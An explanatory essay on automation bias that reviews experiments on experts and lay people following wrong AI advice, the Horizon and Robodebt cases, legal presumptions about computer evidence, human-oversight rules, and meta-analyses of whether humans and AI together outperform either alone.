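The denominator of the 7 per cent figure includes every case in which the model was right and every case in which the expert was wrong from the start, which makes the figure look reassuringly low next to the mammography results. The narrow rate includes only the cases in which the expert was initially right and the model was wrong. If there were, say, 110 of those, the rate would be about 35 per cent.

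*Stuck on Suggestions* takes its measure from *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard and colleagues (2012) of studies of computer aids in medicine. Goddard and colleagues counted "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a range of 6 to 11 per cent in that earlier work and presents its own 7 per cent as consistent with it. It does not give the denominators alongside the older figures, so the agreement may be partly luck.

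It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical systems makes an incorrect judgement 26 per cent more likely. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 12.6 per cent or from 50 to 63 per cent.

Some of the 38 switches may have had little to do with the model. Estimating cell percentages by eye is known to be unreliable, and an expert who says 27 per cent one day could easily say 23 two weeks later without any advice. The study had no comparison group that judged the images twice without the model, so it can't show how often this happens. The same doubt applies to the 29 switches that turned out well.

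The choice of score matters as much as the choice of denominator. When answers were scored by whether they fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the experts lost nine more right answers than they gained by siding with the model. Yet their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. An estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of the line. If the true figure is 27 per cent, moving from 45 to 24 reduces the error from 18 points to three but puts the estimate below 25.

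Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of the 280 estimates in each condition. But in those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it.

When answers are numbers, researchers can also measure how far people move. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

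If an expert first says 20 per cent, the model says 40 and the expert settles on 30, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely. The measure breaks down when the first answer equals the advice, because the divisor is then zero, and it can produce awkward values when someone moves away from the advice or beyond it. The pathology researchers used a variant that always stays between 0 and 1:

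|final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The experts gave the model's estimate an average weight of 0.51, about the same as their own first estimate. In studies of advice between people, the weight is usually nearer 0.3. But averaging two estimates is often the best policy when the judges are independent and about equally good, so a weight of 0.5 is not in itself a sign of bias. The worrying finding is that the experts also moved towards the model's poor estimates, though less than towards its good ones.

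More experienced experts moved less, with the weight lower by 0.06 for each step up in experience (from under five years to five to ten, and so on). This effect is modest compared with the differences in the mammography table, and it probably reflects experts' confidence in their own judgment as much as their skill in spotting the model's errors. The experts were also slightly more confident with the model than without it (3.64 against 3.30 on a five-point scale).

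### Answers that people would not otherwise have given

All the experiments so far score people's answers as right or wrong. But the best response to a hard question is often to admit not knowing, and wrong output can do harm by leading people to give an answer instead.

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's decision as one's own without noticing that the AI made it. They gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right. In their first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, access to an accurate one raised the share of puzzles people solved by about 25 percentage points, and access to a faulty one lowered it by about 15. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, add that people who consulted the faulty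 chatbot became more confident, and that neither payment for right answers nor time pressure removed the effect.

News coverage gave a higher figure. ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026) reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time, but does not specify the denominator. In these experiments, people saw an AI answer only if they asked for one, so the denominator must be the wrong answers they requested. People who ask for help are presumably less sure of themselves than people who don't. Someone who consults the chatbot on half of the puzzles it would get wrong, and accepts 80 per cent of those answers, will accept a wrong answer on 40 per cent of all such puzzles.

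Marcoccia and colleagues counted how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and told participants they could decline to answer. Some participants had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or a string of random typing as declining, and a hesitant guess as an answer.

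In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people with it. The model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored copies of its wrong answers. The figures were then 44 and 3 per cent, which is the largest fall in the series and the one ETV Bharat quoted. The smallest fall, from 17 to 1 per cent, came in an experiment that also asked people how confident they were after every question, which may have encouraged them to guess. Their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

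The third study in the series also tested whether money would help. Half of the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. A note beside every question reminded them of this. The figures below are percentages of all six questions, and the last column is 100 minus the sum of the first two.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
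|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI, no money at stake | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, money at stake | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI, money at stake | 8 | 16 | 76 |

People with the AI were more careful when money was at stake. On average, they asked for its answer on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, declined to answer slightly more often, and got more questions right. But they still answered nearly every question. At these rates, a participant with the AI would have lost 36 cents over the six questions and one without it would have lost three cents, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

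Money raised the share of questions people declined by about nine percentage points without the AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results therefore did not support the researchers' prediction that money would have less effect when the AI was available because a fluent answer would be hard to resist. The pattern was much the same in a further experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically. With money at stake, people declined 7 per cent of questions instead of 1 per cent and got 14 per cent right instead of 7. This fits the maze experiments, in which a larger bonus reduced over-reliance, and suggests that people could have resisted more of the wrong answers.

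Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. The researchers knew that, but the participants did not know that someone had picked the questions to make the model fail, and a chatbot would ordinarily be a fair source of film trivia. Taking the AI's answer is a reasonable gamble for a person who has no idea what colour the uniform was, at least when a wrong answer has no penalty.

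Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 per cent. Because the groups were randomly assigned, this gap of 18 points is good evidence that many participants with the AI gave up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. We cannot tell which participants did this, because nobody answered before seeing the advice.

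### From the experiments to ordinary use

None of these experiments shows how often people follow wrong output in daily life, because the experimenters decided how often the output would be wrong. The aid failed on 12 per cent of events in the flight simulator. The suggestions were wrong on 30 per cent of the mammograms and, for the group with flawed advice, on half of the physicians' cases. The model answered the film questions wrongly almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues found that three newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the film questions correctly, apart from the hardest one. With one of those models, the same participants would probably have accepted its answers just as readily and scored far better.

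The experiments mostly measure *o* in the earlier formula, the response to an error. The frequency of errors, *p*, has to come from the system's record in use. If *o* is 40 per cent and *k* is 0.625, as in the invented table, a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time will spoil one answer in 200. Multiplying a laboratory rate by a real error rate gives only a rough estimate, because people who meet fewer errors tend to check less. *o* may therefore be higher for a system that fails once a month than in any experiment where the system fails every third time.

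Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or casual online workers as participants, and about half of the 22 listed this as a limitation. These participants have less at stake than experts but also know less, so it is not obvious whether the results overstate or understate how often experts follow wrong output. Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI.

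A system can be worth having even if people often follow its wrong advice. According to Sánchez, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Radiologists in the trial may well have followed the AI into some mistakes, as others did in the mammography experiment, which measured only what happens when the advice is wrong. The trial measured the net result of using the AI, which was favourable.

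At least one study has looked for deference in a working clinic. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups talked to PreA for about three and a half minutes before seeing the specialist. PreA then wrote a report listing the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and the specialist read it for an average of 15 seconds. For the third group, the specialist saw only the patient's age and sex. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA by themselves and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.

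To find out whether the specialists were simply adopting PreA's conclusions, the researchers took 876 of their clinical notes, 576 about patients who had used PreA and 300 about patients who had not. They trained a program on two thirds of the notes to tell assisted from unassisted ones, then tested it on the rest. It scored 0.57 on a measure that combines the share of assisted notes it found with the share of its "assisted" labels that were correct. Tossing a coin would score about the same on this mix of notes. The two groups also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments that the specialists recorded.

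Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not adopt PreA's content directly. It is good evidence that they did not copy its text, but the trial was set up to make copying difficult. The specialists read each report on the patient's own phone, so they could not paste it into the hospital's records. Many of the notes also had blank sections, so the program had less text to analyze.

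It is much weaker evidence that the specialists weren't deferring. Among patients who used PreA, the specialist's recorded diagnosis agreed with PreA's in 66.7 per cent of the notes compared. Across the diagnosis and the other parts of the note, the two disagreed in 2.8 to 5.7 per cent of cases, and the specialist had left the rest blank. If PreA usually suggests what a specialist would have concluded anyway, a specialist who accepts the suggestion without thinking will usually write the same note as one who reasons it through. The specialists themselves thought that the reports influenced them. Of the 111, 72 called PreA useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

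The two kinds of specialist would differ only when PreA was wrong, and the trial did not examine those cases separately. Researchers can hardly plant errors in real patients' reports, but they could ask specialists to write down a provisional diagnosis before opening the report. This would apply the judge-adviser design in the clinic, though it would take up some of the minute and a quarter that PreA saved.

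## How courts and public bodies presume that the computer is right

Everyone in the experiments was free to reject the machine's answer. A law or an agency's procedure can remove that freedom by treating an output as correct until someone proves it wrong. Officials then defer to the output even if they all privately doubt it.

### The presumption in English law

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

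In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. According to the Law Gazette, it had concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000, and left the matter to the common law. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that, under the resulting presumption, if a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on its output must then prove that it was.

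Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, traces the presumption to mechanical instruments and argues that the courts have stretched it too far. Judges had long presumed that devices such as traffic lights were working. A broken traffic light usually stays broken long enough for someone to notice, but a program can get one transaction wrong and the next thousand right. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports a similar criticism by the barrister Paul Marshall, who thinks the Law Commission wrongly believed that operators can see most computer errors and that most errors come from what operators type in.

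Section 69 was not much of a safeguard either. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. She was familiar with the tills but was not a computer expert. A prosecutor could therefore satisfy the section with a witness who had never seen the software's code or its record of faults.

### How the presumption worked against Post Office managers

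The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, were held responsible for any money that Horizon showed as missing. The Post Office could prosecute them itself, without going through the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had supported repeal of the earlier law in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, and it then used the new rule in prosecutions that produced more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 prosecutions, which probably includes cases brought by other prosecutors.

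The prosecution still had to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt. But the alleged shortfall was often the main evidence that any money was missing, and because of the presumption, the Post Office did not have to prove that the figure was reliable. A manager who thought the figure was wrong needed evidence of a fault. The Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs that no one in a branch could see, but it did not tell the people it was prosecuting about them.

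Challenging Horizon was no easier in the civil courts. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He represented himself, blamed Horizon and lost in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

The presumption can be dangerous even when an accounting system is very accurate, because prosecutors do not choose accounts at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year. The software creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000, and managers steal money in 60 of the 120,000 accounts. The software is right 99.9 per cent of the time, yet each year it reports 120 false shortfalls and 60 real ones. Two thirds of the managers with a shortfall are innocent. A court that reasons from the system's general reliability overlooks the fact that it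 sees only accounts with a shortfall.

It is unclear how many convictions the presumption caused. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says prosecutors apparently did not invoke it in the Horizon cases, but that the presumption still affected the cases. That is plausible, since prosecutors don't need to cite a rule that everyone in court already accepts. But in at least one trial, that of Seema Misra in 2010, the prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer to defend the system, and the jury convicted her. Legal Cheek also reports that the ministry cautioned that a new rule of evidence would not stop a prosecutor from deliberately withholding documents.

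Prosecutions based on Capture, an older Post Office program, may also have led to wrongful convictions that section 69 did not prevent. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the managers, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture ran from floppy disks that could become corrupted, and that the program itself was wrong. Capture came before Horizon, so these prosecutions would mostly have taken place while section 69 was in force.

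The managers proved their case in 2019, after more than 500 of them sued as a group. By sharing legal costs and using court-ordered disclosure, they obtained evidence that a single defendant could not get. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million trying to stop them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Court of Appeal began overturning many of the convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

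### The position now

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message or a photograph. The line between the two is hard to draw. For example, the ministry classed breathalyser readouts as recorded evidence, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor reading.

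Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the ministry, considers both section 69 and the presumption out of date. Police and prosecutors now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities, for example to match a face to a suspect. Such a system can work as its makers intended and still identify the wrong person, so proof that it was "operating properly" would do little to show that its output was correct.

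In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to restore a duty to show that the relevant hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Ministers of both main parties had resisted such changes. Parallel Parliament quotes Viscount Camrose, a minister in the last Conservative government, as saying that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. A duty to prove every phone and till reliable would slow the courts badly, and most defendants do not dispute the computer evidence.

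Parallel Parliament reports that Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter of the managers, left a meeting with the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). Members had first discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked.

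*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026, leaves the part on hearsay unchanged. The draft would most naturally belong in that part, so the presumption still stands. Even a new rule of procedure may do little for a defendant in the position of the Horizon managers. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how accused people would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament).

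American federal courts have also put off a decision on a rule for machine-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended studying proposed Rule 707 further instead of adopting it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme reversed the burden of proof without changing the law of evidence. From 2016, the Department of Human Services used a program to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year or for a longer period of employment. When the total did not match what someone had reported, the department wrote to them for an explanation. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips or bank statements, the program divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from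 the average.

A simplified example with invented benefit rates shows the fault. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. A claimant may earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. For earnings of *y*, where *y* is at least A$100, the benefit is therefore

500 − 0.5 × (*y* − 100)

and never less than zero.

Someone works for the first 13 fortnights of the year at A$1,600 a fortnight and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the remaining 13. Her income for the year is A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight.

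| For the 13 fortnights out of work | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
| Total benefit due | A$6,500 | A$1,950 |
| Total benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$4,550 |

She was honest and was paid what the law allowed, yet she appears to owe A$4,550. The same averaging implies that she should have received A$150 a fortnight while she was working, but she gets no credit for that because she made no claim. The calculation would have been right for a person who earned A$800 every fortnight, but it goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

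The computer did the division correctly, so it would have passed the English test of whether the machine was operating properly. The error was in the policy, which treated an annual average as evidence of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

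### Why the errors lasted

Horizon and Robodebt continued for years after people began to complain. In both, people who knew a figure was wrong could not easily prove it. A sub-postmaster had no access to Fujitsu's records of bugs. A benefit claimant might need payslips from an employer that had closed years before. The department had legal power to obtain pay records from employers, and its officers had used it before Robodebt, but the new scheme left the task to claimants.

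Officials who doubted the figures had little to gain from acting on their doubts. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *q* that an output is wrong. Following a wrong output costs the official *A* in blame, and overriding a right one costs *B*. An official who cares only about blame will override when

*q* × *A* > (1 − *q*) × *B*, or equivalently *q* > *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

Suppose an official who wants to minimise blame expects blame *A* for following a wrong output and blame *B* for overriding a correct one. If *A* and *B* are equal, the official overrides whenever the output is more likely to be wrong than right. But an official who follows the system can say that they followed procedure, while one who overrides it has to defend a personal judgement. If *B* is nine times *A*, the official needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the output is wrong before overriding it. An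 official who is 80 per cent sure will still follow it, and the claimant is harmed if it is wrong.

Some officials spoke up, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on Robodebt cases. In 2017 she warned her superiors that the department was raising debts people did not owe, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. She could see errors in individual cases but had no power to change the rule that produced them.

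### A human reviewer as the remedy

Lawmakers often respond to such cases by requiring a person to oversee the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing and decisions on public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it.

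The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

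None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in the fields the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Awareness is a modest requirement, since Skitka's students often followed their aid even though they knew it could fail, and training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, but it does not specify how many of a system's errors the overseers should catch.

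In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them depend on people being able to judge which outputs are wrong, but that research shows people do this poorly, accepting many bad outputs and overriding many good ones.

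Green also argued that these policies do harm because they let an agency adopt a doubtful system on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when the system fails. He would instead require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify its use, provide evidence that any planned oversight works, and submit both for public review and approval.

The best reply to Green comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a program that scores the risk to the child. A technical fault caused the program to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. They found that staff were less likely to follow the program's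 recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

These were real errors in a public agency, and the staff did not know that the program was faulty. But they could also read the allegations and the family's records, so they had independent evidence to compare with the score. The case shows that Green's objection is weaker when reviewers have such evidence and know how to use it, which depends partly on design. One county's experience cannot show that reviewers usually use such evidence well.

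Robodebt shows both the value of human review and its limits. When officers checked discrepancies against pay records, they could find cases where averaging gave the wrong answer, and removing that step let the errors through on a huge scale. But a reviewer told to accept averaged income would have approved the same unlawful debts. Requiring justification in advance, as Green proposes, would have been more useful there, because the arithmetic already showed the fault.

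### The case that the law distrusts machines too much

Legal scholars mostly worry that people trust machines too much, but Woods argues in *Robophobia* that the more common and harmful mistake is to reject machines that do better than people. He thinks a system should be judged by whether it outperforms the existing method, and that courts and governments tend to demand perfection instead. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor stopped the company's tests. He announced no comparable change in policy over crashes involving human drivers, which killed 1,010 people in the state that year.

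Woods finds the same distrust in the courts. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program's estimate of an offender's risk, but not to treat it as the deciding factor. He also cites a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to an autonomous vehicle than to a human-driven car for the same conduct, and awarded the victim more in damages. Woods regards the requirement for a "human in the loop" as another sign of distrust, because it can preserve a person's role even when that makes decisions less accurate. Green also doubts this standard remedy, but worries that reviewers will approve bad systems, while Woods worries that they will worsen the decisions of good ones.

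Some of Woods's evidence is weak. He cites Tesla's report of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance technology engaged, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American drivers in general. Drivers tend to use the technology on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, so the roughly sevenfold difference overstates the benefit. He also chose his examples to illustrate a problem, and he does not count cases of excessive trust for comparison. The examples show that the law sometimes distrusts machines unreasonably, but not that it does so more often than it trusts them too much.

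Many of Woods's examples concern whether to let a machine do a job. The English presumption applies later, once an organisation has chosen a system and wants to use its output against someone. A legal system can easily keep a good machine out of court and also protect a bad one from questions once its output is admitted. Woods's test requires evidence that a system performs better than what it replaced, so it would not have excused Horizon or Robodebt. Under the presumption, the Post Office did not have to offer any such evidence, and officers checking pay records would have been more accurate than Robodebt's averaging in every case where a person's income was irregular enough to matter.

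## When a person and a system together beat the better of the two

Woods would judge a machine by whether it outperforms the method it replaces. But organisations often keep the person and add the system, hoping that the two will do better together. This could mean augmentation, where the pair outperforms the person alone, or synergy, where the pair outperforms both the person alone and the system alone.

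Some researchers call synergy complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by comparing errors on the same set of cases. If *E* is the total error, there is synergy when

*E*(together) < the smaller of *E*(person) and *E*(system)

The students in Skitka's study showed clear augmentation but almost no synergy. With the aid, they scored about five events in 100 higher than without it, but less than one event higher than they would have by always following its recommendations.

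A clinic that will keep its radiologist in any case only needs augmentation, meaning that she reads scans better with the system than without it. If the clinic is deciding whether she needs to read every scan, it has to know whether she and the system together do better than the system alone.

Synergy is a demanding test, but passing it may not mean much. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it compares the pair only with its own members. If a person is right 40 per cent of the time and a system 45 per cent, they have synergy if together they reach 50 per cent, which would be too inaccurate for a hospital. The definition also ignores time and effort, so a one-point gain counts the same whether it took a glance or an hour's discussion. And because the comparison requires the true answers, a doctor can use it to check how well a pairing worked on past cases, but not to decide whom to believe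 about a current patient.

### What the pooled experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. A 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), most of those experiments predated today's leading language models, and many used simple programs that sort cases into categories.

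Some experiments score accuracy and others score speed or the quality of an essay. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to a measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score together − average score alone) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely individuals differ. *J* is a correction factor, needed because small experiments tend to overestimate differences. It is about 0.98 for an experiment with 40 people and approaches 1 as the number of people grows.

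| Comparison | *g* in 2024 | *g* in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 20. A *g* of 0.53 means they would average about 71 with the system, which is higher than roughly 70 per cent of people score alone. A *g* of −0.35 means the pair would score about seven points less than the better of the two alone. So on average there was augmentation but no synergy. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the 2026 figures run from 0.45 to 0.61 and from −0.52 to −0.18, so neither result looks like chance.

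The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI working alone. The other experiments could not have detected synergy without that score for comparison. Experiments that measure the AI alone may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Choosing the better of two averages after the experiment also biases the comparison slightly against the pair. Even if person and system are equally good, one will average higher by chance, and the pair is compared with that higher average. With 50 independent scores in each group, this would lower *g* by about 0.08, which could explain some of the shortfall but not most of it.

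Results also varied widely between experiments. The statistic *I*² estimates the share of this variation that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. It was about 93 per cent for augmentation and 94 per cent for synergy in the 2026 analysis, and Margondai and colleagues give 97.7 per cent for the 2024 analysis. A hospital therefore can't use the average to predict how its own doctors will do with a particular program.

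Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that could explain the variation. People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were at the task. The AI outperformed people by more in decision tasks than in creative tasks, where the two performed about equally well. Workers hired online gained less than other participants. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI divided the task between them.

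Augmentation was also greater when the AI explained its answers. This is compatible with the experiments described earlier, in which explanations made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its output will raise their scores. People who accept everything will do exactly as well as the system, so greater acceptance can produce a large augmentation effect without any synergy.

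None of these comparisons establishes a cause. The researchers examined each feature separately and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. Experiments that divided the labour may also have had easier tasks or better-trained participants.

### Trusting an automated review

For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new studies appear. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and call this a "sanity check" because the samples were small and they did the checking themselves.

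They also had a model from a different company repeat a sample of the work. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of those made from titles and abstracts, and 83 per cent of those made from the full text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. By the same calculation as for the clerk's invoices, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in almost 10 per cent of all the papers. The true rate could be even higher if the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, which Vaccaro and colleagues say is possible.

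The strongest evidence for the result is the 2024 analysis, which reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies and did not use the automated process. The finding also held without the unusual experiments, although the shortfall against the better of the two shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The size of the augmentation effect is less certain. Small experiments showed larger gains than big ones, which can happen when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, but a second test for missing studies found no sign of this.

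### Counting the same evidence twice

People can fail to improve on a good system because they rely on it too much or too little, but also because they and the system may be looking at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who does not realise that an AI's recommendation already takes key test results into account. She adds the results to the recommendation and so counts them twice. Treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they are not is called correlation neglect.

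The consequences can be serious when a disease is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patient in 1,000 has a disease and that a doctor will treat anyone whose chance of having it is above 50 per cent. She finds a sign of the disease and an AI gives a warning, each 50 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Either one alone raises the patient's chance from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is too low for treatment.

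If the sign and the warning are independent, together they raise the chance to about 71 per cent, and the doctor is right to treat. Combining them is especially valuable here because neither alone would have justified treatment. But if the AI gave its warning because it detected the same sign, the chance is still only 5 per cent. A doctor who overlooks this will take the agreement as confirmation and treat a patient who is probably healthy.

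### A model of joint accuracy

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formula for yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand. They treat evidence as a collection of cues, each favouring yes or no. The person and the system each have some cues, and may have some in common.

Each side adds up its cues to get a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. A positive total therefore favours yes. Adding is correct for independent cues because independent evidence multiplies the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

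The capability of each side, written τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, measures how informative its cues are in total. When the true answer is yes, a side with capability τ gets a log-likelihood ratio that averages τ and varies around that average with a variance of 2τ. When the answer is no, the average is −τ. A side that answers according to the sign of its total is therefore right with probability

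Φ(√(τ ÷ 2))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Suppose a person has ten equally informative cues and a capability of 1, and a system has five such cues and a capability of 0.5. Working alone, the person is right with probability Φ(0.707), or 76.0 per cent, and the system with probability Φ(0.5), or 69.1 per cent.

The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's cues that the person already has. It is 0 if all five of the system's cues are new to her and 1 if all five are among her ten.

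The person then multiplies her own log-likelihood ratio by a weight w_H and the system's by a weight w_A, adds the two, and answers according to the sign. Her weights depend on two features of her behaviour. One is her awareness of the overlap, *a*, which runs from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she judges it correctly. The other is her trust, *b*, which is 1 if she gives the system's evidence its full weight and less than 1 if she discounts it. In the model, the weights are

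w_H = (τ_H − *a*λτ_A) ÷ (τ_H − *a*²λ²τ_A)

w_A = *b* × τ_H × (1 − *a*λ) ÷ (τ_H − *a*²λ²τ_A)

and the probability that she answers correctly is Φ(*r*), where

*r* = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) ÷ √(2 × (w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A τ_A λ))

The top of the fraction is the average strength of her combined evidence for the right answer. The bottom measures how much that evidence varies by chance, and its last term contains λ because misleading cues do more damage when they count twice.

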